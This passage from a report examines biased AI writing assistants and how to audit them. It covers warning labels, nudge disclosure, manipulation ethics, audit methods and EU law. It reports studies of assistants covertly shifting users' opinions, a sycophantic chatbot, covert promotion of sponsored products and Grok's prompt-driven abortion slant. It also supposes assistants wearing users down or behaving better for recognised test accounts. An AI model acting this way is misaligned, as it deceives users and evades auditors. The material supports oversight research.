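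The messages were short. The paper compares them to ChatGPT's brief, general notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information (quoted in *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a post on the design blog Unsung). This makes the test realistic, but a more detailed message might have worked better. A general call for caution also gives little protection against an argument that is accurate but one-sided, because a fact check would find no errors in it.

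The debriefing also came after participants had finished their essays, and it gave them no way to work out how far their opinions had moved. Even knowing the assistant was biased, they couldn't tell whether to adjust their answers by, say, half a point or two points. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions.

### Telling writers what AI tends to change

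Röttger and colleagues tried more specific messages with 669 new writers. As before, each writer wrote a political paragraph, edited an AI version and chose between the two. One group saw a pop-up about two effects that earlier writers had disliked, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". A second group read about two effects that earlier writers had welcomed, a third read about all four, and a control group saw no pop-up. Writers who saw a pop-up had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing.

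None of the messages reliably changed what writers did. The control group edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version in 57.8% of cases, and the other groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. No readers rated these paragraphs, so the study can't show whether the messages led writers to make better edits.

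Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortions probably does not explain why writers prefer AI text. That seems right if it means ignorance of the general tendency. But a writer who believes that AI usually makes people sound more extreme may still not notice the effect in the paragraph on the screen.

Telling writers how a specific paragraph misrepresents them would be more useful, but it is hard to do accurately. For their later reranking experiment, the researchers trained models to predict where readers would place a writer's opinion on a 100-point scale. The predictions were off by an average of about 6 points when based on an AI paragraph and about 9 when based on the writer's bullet points. The AI's average exaggeration in that experiment was only 7.4 points, so many individual warnings would be mistaken.

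### Alerts on search results

Warnings have worked better on search engines. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) asked 3,600 people, mostly Americans, to research the two main candidates for British prime minister in 2015, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Everyone used a mock search engine with the same 30 results. It listed pages favouring Cameron first for some participants and pages favouring Miliband first for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. Before and after searching, participants said whom they would vote for.

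When the ranking was biased and users saw no alert, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, so 100 supporters became 139. A banner naming the favoured candidate reduced the rise to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result showing which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates prevented the effect altogether.

The labels also changed how people searched. Participants who saw them spent more time on lower-ranked pages, especially around the 16th result, where the ranking switched to the other candidate. Some people may have changed their answers just to show they had not been fooled. But the people warned about slanted autocomplete had the same reason, and their opinions still shifted.

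### Timing, detail and task

The search alerts stayed on screen and named a candidate, whereas the autocomplete warnings were general and appeared once. Two experiments with chatbots suggest that even a specific warning at the right moment is not enough.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner above the whole conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

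The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. Trust fell by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, and the margin of error includes a fall of about 0.2. The banners may therefore have reduced this part of the influence as much as they reduced trust, but both effects would be small.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot secretly promoted those titles, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 55.5% did. The difference was not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 percentage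 points.

| Task | Message | When it appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an essay with slanted autocomplete | Brief, general warning of bias | Once, before or after writing | No significant reduction in the opinion shift |
| Choosing between one's own paragraph and the AI's | Named particular distortions | Before editing and before choosing | No reliable change in edits or choices |
| Discussing a personal conflict | Said the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong | Throughout | Less trust, no reliable change in judgement |
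| Choosing a book with a chatbot | Warning, plus a label on each promoted book | Beforehand and throughout | Promoted choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |
| Researching two candidates | Named the favoured candidate | Throughout | Rise in support fell from 39.0% to 22.1% |
| Researching two candidates | Named the candidate and labelled each result | Throughout | Rise in support fell from 39.0% to 13.8% |

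The nature of the task probably explains much of the difference. The search engine influenced people through the order of its results, and they could correct for that by reading further down to find the other side's pages. A writer who learns that autocomplete is slanted must think of the missing arguments alone. The book-selling chatbot put some titles first and also gave people reasons to want them, and labeling those titles "Sponsored" does not rebut the reasons.

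Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on vaccine searches that fits this explanation. General warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless accompanied by clear factual information. A slanted writing assistant might therefore do more good by showing what it had left out, such as an argument for fracking beside one against it. Offering both sides by default, as the alternating search results did, would go further, but it would change the assistant's norms instead of disclosing them.

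### Asking writers for their reasons

Making writers explain their decisions also reduces the assistant's influence. In the classroom experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted far fewer of the flawed suggestions and about as many of the sound ones. Every student had seen a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, so this improvement was in addition to any effect of the note.

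Extra clicks alone did not seem to help. When students could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so. When they had to decide on each one separately, 31% still accepted all eight. The share was 16% among students who also had to give reasons, although this difference was borderline statistically significant.

The request for reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. A hint alone should have made students warier of the sound suggestions too, but it didn't. The extra time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among students who did not accept everything, those giving reasons took a median of about five minutes over the eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for the others. People might accept that delay when an assistant rewrites an essay, but few would accept it for a single word choice such as "landlord".

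The experiment also tested judgements of quality, not of values. A made-up theory is wrong whatever the student believes, whereas the choice of "property owner" depends on the writer's values. The researchers did not measure whether giving reasons protects a writer's opinions, and it could instead make them more likely to change. A writer who accepts "property owner" and types "sounds more respectful" has argued for the norm in their own words, and both self-perception and dissonance theory predict that this can change a person's attitude.

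### Nudges that people know about

Research on nudges has examined the first aim for longer. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", so disclosing them would weaken them. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the experiments that followed. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) disclosed a default in hypothetical choices about end-of-life treatment, and Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) disclosed one in real donations to charity. Neither team found that disclosure significantly changed people's choices. Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, Michaelsen found one in which disclosure weakened the nudge, reducing the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

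*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosing a nudge increased compliance on average. However, most of the experiments had no group without a nudge, so they could not separate the effect of the nudge from that of the message about it. In the few experiments that included such a group, disclosure had no significant effect in either direction.

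A message about a nudge can itself persuade people. In one experiment that Michaelsen discusses, the disclosure affected behaviour at least as much as the default it described. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people complied more with digital defaults when the organisation volunteered information about them. According to the review *Nudgeability*, this is probably because people treat a default as an expert recommendation. In experiments on choosing university courses, the default was more effective when the disclosure named the university administration as its source. A notice that reads "our language experts recommend this term" could likewise make the "landlord" flag harder to refuse.

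These results come from a narrow set of situations. Defaults account for 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues analysed, and nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory. Many participants also didn't understand the disclosure, and in several studies only about half or fewer answered simple multiple-choice questions about it correctly. In another study, 71% of students noticed an undisclosed default. People with and without a disclosure may therefore have behaved similarly because they knew much the same things.

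### Helping people choose

The evidence looks somewhat better for the second aim. Ibrahim and colleagues found that explicit banners made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, which is what a useful warning about a product should do. A banner that only labeled the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect, even on trust.

The book experiment shows that some people want to revise a choice once they know how they came to make it. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored"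 labels all along, so they had evidently not learned everything that mattered to them from the labels.

The pop-ups about distorted paragraphs are harder to judge by this standard. If writers understood that AI would make them seem more extreme and accepted that in exchange for clearer prose, the pop-ups succeeded even though nobody's behaviour changed. But if writers could not see the exaggeration in their own paragraph, they could not make that trade knowingly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

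Telling users about an assistant's norms is also less useful when the alternatives are similar. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, readers rated 20 qualities on a 100-point scale. The average change across those qualities was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. A writer who disliked the distortion could switch between the three and notice little difference.

Telling people about an influence tends to make them more willing to accept it. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, shoppers were substantially more willing to accept the idea of a grocery cart pre-filled with climate-friendly products when they were told about the pre-filling. Michaelsen also cites experiments in which people thought worse of an organisation after learning about its nudge only afterwards. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose early.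 But a company can win approval with a notice that leaves its influence unchanged, and users may think the notice protects them.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Naaman called the effect of slanted autocomplete "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum explain why subtlety might matter morally. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which takes away acceptable options, can both be open, but people who are being manipulated do not realise that someone else is steering their decision.

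By this definition, Gmail's suggestion of "him" was not manipulation, because nobody intended it. A deliberately slanted assistant could be manipulative, and disclosure then seems to solve the problem, because the influence is no longer hidden.

That depends on whether users can recognise the assistant's influence when it occurs. Bovens distinguished between telling people that an organisation uses a certain type of nudge and enabling them to recognise each instance. A general warning about autocomplete does only the first. When autocomplete suggests a sentence about the Eighth Amendment halfway through an essay, a writer who has read the warning may still take it for help with wording and miss its influence on the argument.

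Suppose a better notice let writers recognise every slanted suggestion, but their opinions still shifted by the same amount. They would no longer be deceived, and whether they were still wronged would depend largely on whether they had chosen the influence. Someone who installs an assistant to write more inclusively, knowing that it may also change their views, has little to complain about. An employee who has to use the same assistant knows about the influence but has not agreed to it.

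Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. Michael Klenk has argued that manipulators are always careless about whether they give people good reasons, but only sometimes covert. On that view, a developer is still manipulating users if it publishes a notice mainly to avoid blame, knowing that the notice does not reduce the assistant's influence. This seems the better account of a deliberately slanted assistant. For an honest but contested norm, such as the one behind "property owner", a clear explanation and an easy way to refuse it would probably answer both objections.

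### Four ways to explain the "landlord" flag

The simplest form of disclosure is a general disclaimer, such as "Suggestions may reflect particular values". The autocomplete experiment tested messages much like this, and they did not reduce the shift in opinion. A general disclaimer also does little to help users choose, because it doesn't tell them which values are involved or what they can do about them.

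A reason shown beside the suggestion is more useful. If the assistant explains that it suggests "property owner" because some readers find "landlord" old-fashioned, the user can consider whether the letter's recipient is one of them. The nudge experiments suggest that such a message could increase acceptance, which isn't a problem if the reason is good and users weigh it. But in Tao and colleagues' experiment, some students who accepted a flawed suggestion simply repeated the AI's rationale. So the assistant should also give the main reason against the change, which here is that "property owner" leaves out the tenant.

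A public list of norms would reach fewer users, since most people will never read it. Its main readers would be journalists, researchers and employers choosing software. It can also cover norms that a message beside a suggestion can't, such as Gmail's decision to leave out gendered pronouns, which puts nothing on the screen to explain. But a list contains only the norms that the developer knows about. The models that made posts more favourable to gun control had been instructed to preserve the writer's meaning, so a list of their instructions would not have revealed the bias.

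The assistant could also wait until a user has dismissed the flag several times, then show a single notice: "This flag is part of our inclusive-language advice. Stop flagging 'landlord' in this document, stop everywhere, or turn off all advice of this kind?" None of the experiments above included such a notice, but it avoids some of the weaknesses they exposed, because it names the norm, appears when the user has reason to care, and lets the user act on it. The developer would also learn from the answer how widely the user meant the dismissals to apply. The notice should not return after the user closes it, or it would become a nuisance too.

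The notice's main weakness is that it reaches only users who reject a suggestion. A user who accepts "property owner" every time would never learn that the suggestion reflects a contested norm, even though that user's writing may have changed the most. The assistant could also show the notice once after a user has accepted the suggestion several times.

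## How can this kind of influence be audited?

A single user can rarely tell whether a writing assistant favours one side, because any one edit may be a reasonable choice of words. An auditor has to compare many texts or many people. The four main ways to do this require very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output test | Ordinary access to the assistant | Which way its edits and drafts lean | Whether writers keep the text or change their minds |
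| Removing instructions | The system prompt, and a way to run the model without parts of it | Which instruction causes a lean | Leanings the model learned in training |
| Holdout experiment | Control over which users get suggestions | Changes in users' opinions | Which suggestion or design choice caused them |
| Log audit | Records of suggestions and responses | How often the assistant shows and repeats suggestions in each direction | Opinions, and anything the log leaves out |

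### Testing with texts from both sides

An auditor can give the assistant texts from both sides of a dispute and score the opinion in each one before and after editing. Tsirtsis and colleagues found evidence of directional bias in edited posts with a test of this kind. For each topic, they took up to 200 Twitter posts in favour and up to 200 against. They asked each model to improve every post, using three differently worded requests, and collected five responses to each request.

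Five classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier converts a text into a list of numbers and checks whether it is closer to the average of the posts that people had labelled as in favour or to the average of those labelled as against. The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before. For each combination of model and topic, the researchers then fitted this equation:

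bias of an edit = *a* + *b* × side + post effect + request effect + remaining variation

If *side* is +½ for posts in favour and −½ for posts against, *a* is the average bias across both sides, which is the directional bias, and *b* is the bias for posts in favour minus the bias for posts against. If an assistant makes both sides more extreme by the same amount, *a* is 0 and *b* is positive. If it raises posts in favour by 0.02 and posts against by 0.10, *a* is 0.06 and *b* is −0.08.

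The post and request effects make this a mixed-effects model. They account for posts and ways of asking that lead to unusually large changes. Without them, the model would treat 15 edits of one odd post as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

The auditor needs posts both for and against a position because the scores are noisy. A post that scores very low partly by chance will tend to score higher after any edit, even a neutral one. Someone who tested only hostile posts could mistake this rise for a bias in favour of the position. With equal numbers of posts on each side, these errors roughly cancel out.

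The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, but these were common for some topics. When a version of Google's Gemma 3 improved posts against feminism, the classifiers scored 61% of the results as in favour. Only 0.4% of the posts in favour were scored as against it after editing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Random classifier errors would be unlikely to produce such lopsided results.

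Systematic errors are a bigger worry. In one example, someone joked on Twitter that people kept asking if they were going to be a vicar, and that they were scared it might happen. A larger Gemma model added a request for prayers, and the post's score for supporting atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The edit made the post more religious in tone, but neither version takes a position on atheism. An auditor should therefore also ask people to rate a sample of the edits.

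### How many texts are enough?

The number of texts an auditor needs depends on the size of the bias and on how much it varies between texts. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real bias (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula is then

number of texts = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ average shift)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. To detect an average shift of 0.03 when the standard deviation is 0.15, the auditor needs (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.03)², or about 196 texts. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many.

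These have to be 196 different texts. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.15 combines a standard deviation of 0.12 between texts with one of 0.09 between edits of the same text. Averaging five edits of each text would then reduce the number of texts needed to about 140, which is still far more than a fifth of 196.

Testing many topics also creates false alarms. If an unbiased assistant takes 13 separate tests at the 5% level, there is a 49% chance that at least one will seem to show bias. The auditor can use a stricter threshold, or name the topics of most concern in advance.

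### Asking the model for its opinions

A model's answers to an opinion questionnaire are a poor guide to how it edits, although a questionnaire would be easier to run than a test of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between stated opinions and editing bias, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in that bias.

That figure is uncertain because the comparison covers only five models and six topics. With 30 data points, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.06 to 0.67. The models also gave similar answers to one another, so the data provide less evidence than 30 independent points would. Even a correlation of 0.67 would leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

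### IssueBench

An input-output test can also give the assistant only a topic, which shows what it writes when the user has given no opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind.

The team wanted prompts that resembled real requests. According to the 2025 version of the paper, they started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots and picked out those that asked for help writing about a political issue. Annotators replaced the issue with a blank but kept the original spelling, as in "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 templates. The researchers combined them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version (for example, "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), to make 2.49 million prompts. They used a sample of 1,000 templates in their own tests, and a language model rated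 each response on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against.

A model had a consistent stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell at the same point on the scale. All ten models had one on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, taking a side on 111 and staying neutral on 69. Some of these leanings are welcome, such as opposition to domestic violence. However, one of the issues GPT-4o mini supported most consistently was "the use of gender-inclusive language", the norm that caused the dispute over Google Docs.

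The positive and negative versions of the prompts show how well a written instruction overrides a default. When asked, GPT-4o mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues and against 197. But for 77 of the positive prompts, it usually added an unrequested point for the other side. Across the ten models, a wholly negative text was harder to get on issues where the default was more favourable.

The researchers also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They scored support from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour). The models' scores differed from Democratic voters' by an average of 0.27 and from Republican voters' by 0.77. The issues may not be typical of American politics, and the volunteers may not be typical voters.

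In IssueBench, the models' leanings were very similar overall and differed most clearly on Chinese politics, but all the prompts were in English. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested 60 American and Chinese issues with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese, and found that both the prompt's language and the country where the model was developed affected the bias. On issues related to China, language mattered more. An audit in English can therefore miss a bias that users see in Chinese.

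IssueBench tests whole drafts, so it cannot show how an assistant edits an existing text or which words it flags. An assistant could write balanced essays about housing and still flag "landlord" every time.

### Removing instructions one at a time

When an input-output test finds a lean, an auditor who knows the system prompt can look for the cause by deleting one instruction, rerunning the test and comparing the results. Tsirtsis and colleagues could do this with "Explain this post" because X publishes the prompt. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, and asked Grok to explain every post five times. Each explanation contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified the claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

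Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval: 9 to 38) and contradicted pro-choice posts 4 points more often than pro-life ones (1 to 8).

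X's prompt contains four guidelines for a good response, so the researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The third is to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of others' disapproval). Including it increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28), about five-sixths of the 24-point total, and the gap in opposition by 5 points (2 to 8). No other guideline significantly increased both gaps, and neither gap was statistically significant without the third.

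Because the posts were the same in every run, differences between the pro-life and pro-choice posts cannot explain the change. The result may not extend to other topics, since the posts were all about abortion and dated from 2016. The same guideline could tilt Grok the other way on an issue where it treats a conservative view as mainstream. The researchers also ran Grok through xAI's developer interface, so they tested a reconstruction of the feature.

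Removing one instruction at a time can miss instructions that overlap. Suppose a system prompt contains both "use respectful terms" and "avoid old-fashioned words", and either is enough to make the assistant suggest "property owner". Removing only one would change nothing, so the auditor might conclude that neither has an effect. Removing each pair together would catch this, but a prompt with ten instructions has 45 pairs, and 1,024 possible combinations in total.

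The method also cannot detect a lean that comes from training. Since most companies keep their system prompts private, it is mainly useful to developers checking their own products.

### Withholding suggestions from some users

None of the tests so far involves a person deciding which text to keep, which can change the result. Hossain and colleagues also tested their chatbots without any students. When the stereotyping chatbot wrote career plans alone, the share of sentences about goals and achievement was 34 percentage points higher for men than for women. In the essays of students who used it, the gap was 24 points, so the test without students showed the correct direction but overstated the size.

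The chatbot that had instructions to avoid stereotypes may have made students' essays more even-handed. Students who used it had a gap of 3 points, compared with 12 points without AI. An auditor who looked only at the chatbot's own text would have missed this possible effect, because the output test found a gap of just 2 points, which might suggest that the chatbot would have no influence on students.

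A holdout experiment is the only one of the four methods that measures whether opinions change. The developer randomly chooses some users to get no suggestions, or neutral ones, and surveys everyone before and after. The analysis has to include all the users assigned to each group, even those who accepted no suggestions. Comparing only the users who accepted suggestions with the holdout would create the same selection problem as in the autocomplete experiments.

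With the same power and false-alarm rate as before, the formula for two groups is

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The developer needs about 2,260 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 points on a five-point scale when the standard deviation is 1.2. Detecting the shift of nearly half a point in the autocomplete experiment on standardised tests would take only about 90 per group. The developer can also ask for people's opinions beforehand and adjust for them. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number needed to detect the 0.1-point difference, to about 1,150 per group.

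A bigger problem is that most users seldom write about politics. Suppose only one user in ten writes about the topic, and the assistant shifts those users by 0.1 points. The average shift across all users is then 0.01, and detecting it would take about 226,000 people per group. The developer can avoid this by having the software identify, in both groups, when it would first show a slanted suggestion, but show the suggestion to only one group. The developer can then compare only the people who reached that point. The comparison should use the first such moment because later ones depend on what earlier suggestions led people to write.

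People who find the suggestions annoying may stop answering the surveys, which would make the groups less comparable. The developer should check whether similar shares of each group drop out.

### Consent and privacy

Users who click through general terms of service have hardly agreed to take part in research on their political opinions. But users might write differently if the developer explained the full hypothesis beforehand. Hossain and colleagues told students that they were studying how people write career plans with and without AI, and afterwards revealed their interest in gender bias. A developer could similarly invite users to join a study of how writing tools affect people, let them leave at any time and explain the details at the end. Volunteers may not be typical of all users, but the comparison between randomly assigned groups would still be fair.

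A holdout is easier to justify than the laboratory experiments in one respect, because it only withholds suggestions the product already makes. Employees need more protection than other users, since they may not feel free to refuse a study their employer has arranged.

EU data protection law treats political opinions as a sensitive category, so the developer would need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to survey users' politics. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July amendment extended the legal basis for some data processing to detect bias. It's doubtful that this would cover such a survey, which measures the effect on people rather than bias in the system.

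Software on a user's device could count the slanted suggestions it shows and send the researchers only that number and the survey answers, so they would not need to read anyone's drafts. This would protect people who write about their health or their employer, but the device would need a reliable way to recognise a slanted suggestion.

Developers in the EU must also follow the transparency rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on those rules exempt systems that exist solely for scientific research, but not tests in real-world conditions. Developers who run a holdout experiment on a real product may therefore have to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. This would not spoil the experiment, because knowing that doesn't reveal which way the suggestions lean.

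### Reading the logs

An auditor can use a company's logs, without a survey, to check whether its assistant pushes harder toward one side. For each dispute, the auditor compares how often the assistant shows suggestions on each side, how often users dismiss them, and how often dismissed suggestions reappear. The table gives invented figures for an assistant that sometimes flags "landlord" and sometimes flags "property owner".

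| | Flag on "landlord" | Flag on "property owner" |
|---|---|---|
| Times users typed the term | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags shown | 6,000 (60%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Flags dismissed | 4,500 (75%) | 2,250 (75%) |
| Later uses of the term by people who had dismissed the flag | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Flags shown on those later uses | 1,500 (50%) | 150 (10%) |

Users dismissed both flags equally often, so a developer who looked only at dismissal rates would see no difference. But the assistant was twice as likely to flag "landlord" and five times as likely to flag it again after a dismissal. The auditor has to divide each term's flags by the number of times users typed it, because people use "landlord" more often and an assistant that treated both terms alike would still flag it more.

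Auditors can also use logs to check whether the assistant respects explicit overrides. After a user clicks "do not suggest this again", the suggestion should never reappear, even after a software update. Auditors can then check whether the assistant repeats suggestions most to users who have given in before, which would be a warning sign that it has learned to wear people down.

Someone still has to decide which way each suggestion leans, and critics of Google Docs disagreed about this even for "property owner". Reporting results for each pair of terms avoids some of this argument and lets readers apply their own political labels.

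A log records what users did but not what they thought, so a fall in dismissals is hard to interpret. The log can also omit suggestions that the assistant withheld, such as Gmail's gendered pronouns, unless the developer records them.

### Why one test account is not enough

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs. They can open an account and record what the assistant suggests, but if the assistant adapts to its users, a new account shows only the default. A user who has dismissed the suggestion "property owner" 20 times may see different suggestions. The auditor's own clicks also change the account, so repeating a test may give a different result.

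An auditor could use simulated users, which are accounts controlled by software. Each account types the same documents in the same order but follows a different script for responding to suggestions. One type might dismiss every flag on "landlord" and accept everything else. A second would do the same with "property owner", and a third would dismiss nothing. The auditor can then measure how many dismissals it takes to stop each flag, and whether dismissing the flag on "landlord" also stops the one on "mankind".

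The auditor needs many accounts of each type, because companies often test different versions of a product on different users. Suppose that a flag returns after five dismissals for 60% of the accounts that reject "property owner" and for 40% of the accounts that reject the opposite suggestion. The auditor would need about 95 accounts of each type to detect that difference with 80% power.

Scripts cannot show how real people would respond. Gröner and Chiou found that an assistant which improved with simulated users did much worse with human ones. That matters less here, because the auditor is testing how the assistant reacts to a known pattern of dismissals. A greater risk is that the company will block the accounts, since many services forbid automated ones, or will recognise them and make the assistant behave better for them. Recruiting real users who agree to share their suggestions would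 reduce this risk, but they would be harder to match.

### Who can compel an audit?

Outsiders can run input-output tests without a company's help, but the other methods usually require its cooperation or a law that compels it. The most relevant laws are the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 according to the law firm Cooley, and the Digital Services Act, whose Article 25 restricts manipulative interfaces. The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

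| Provision | What it does | Does it cover slanted suggestions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Probably only in extreme cases |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to mark AI-generated text | It reveals that AI was involved, but not which way it leans |
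| AI Act, Article 53 | Requires makers of general-purpose models to document their testing and tell other developers about the models' limitations | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks" | Disputed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks | Disputed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Requires those platforms to pay for independent audits | It depends largely on Article 34 |
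| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks | It depends largely on Article 34 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act leave a gap. The AI Act's examples of systemic risk include illegal, false and discriminatory content, but a post that an assistant has nudged towards gun control need not be any of these. The Digital Services Act does list harm to civic discourse and elections, but they think judges might not count biased edits without proof that the edits cause such harm. In the study's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) said that neither law directly addresses influence through drafting, editing or adding context.

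Their paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and national authorities can enforce it. Since 2 December, the duty to mark AI-generated content has also covered systems that were on the market before August, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 50 does little about value-laden suggestions. It exempts tools that help with standard editing, which includes correcting spelling and grammar, according to the Commission's press release. The Commission's guidelines also exclude very short outputs such as single words, so a flag on "landlord" would probably not need a mark. A separate exemption covers tools that do not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. If a company claimed this exemption for a rewriting tool, an input-output test that found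 a large directional bias would be good evidence that the tool does not qualify.

Article 55 can also be read the opposite way. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can comply with that article, names "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. Its definition includes influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect", which fits slanted autocomplete well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that providers following the code must always assess this risk. In most cases they must also appoint independent evaluators and give them relevant information, including the system prompt. The evaluators could then test the prompt's instructions one at a time.

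The code's definition also refers to "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A deliberately slanted assistant with millions of users could meet this definition, but an unintended bias probably would not. The code is voluntary and covers only the most advanced models, as its chairs explain in a statement published with the *AI Act Documents*. An evaluation of the underlying model might not cover an instruction that a separate company adds to its own writing assistant.

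The Digital Services Act may offer a better way to audit an editing tool on a large social network. Article 34 covers foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, a phrase that isn't limited to false content. On this reading, a platform should assess its editing tool before anyone has proved that the tool changes votes, and approved researchers could request its logs under Article 40. Even a popular word processor for private documents would normally fall outside these duties.

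Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model directly, and Orrick reports that the July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role. But none of these provisions clearly requires a company to run a holdout experiment. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it does not require a platform to withhold suggestions from some users so that researchers can measure the effect. Independent researchers could instead recruit volunteers and use a browser extension to hide the suggestions from a random half of them.
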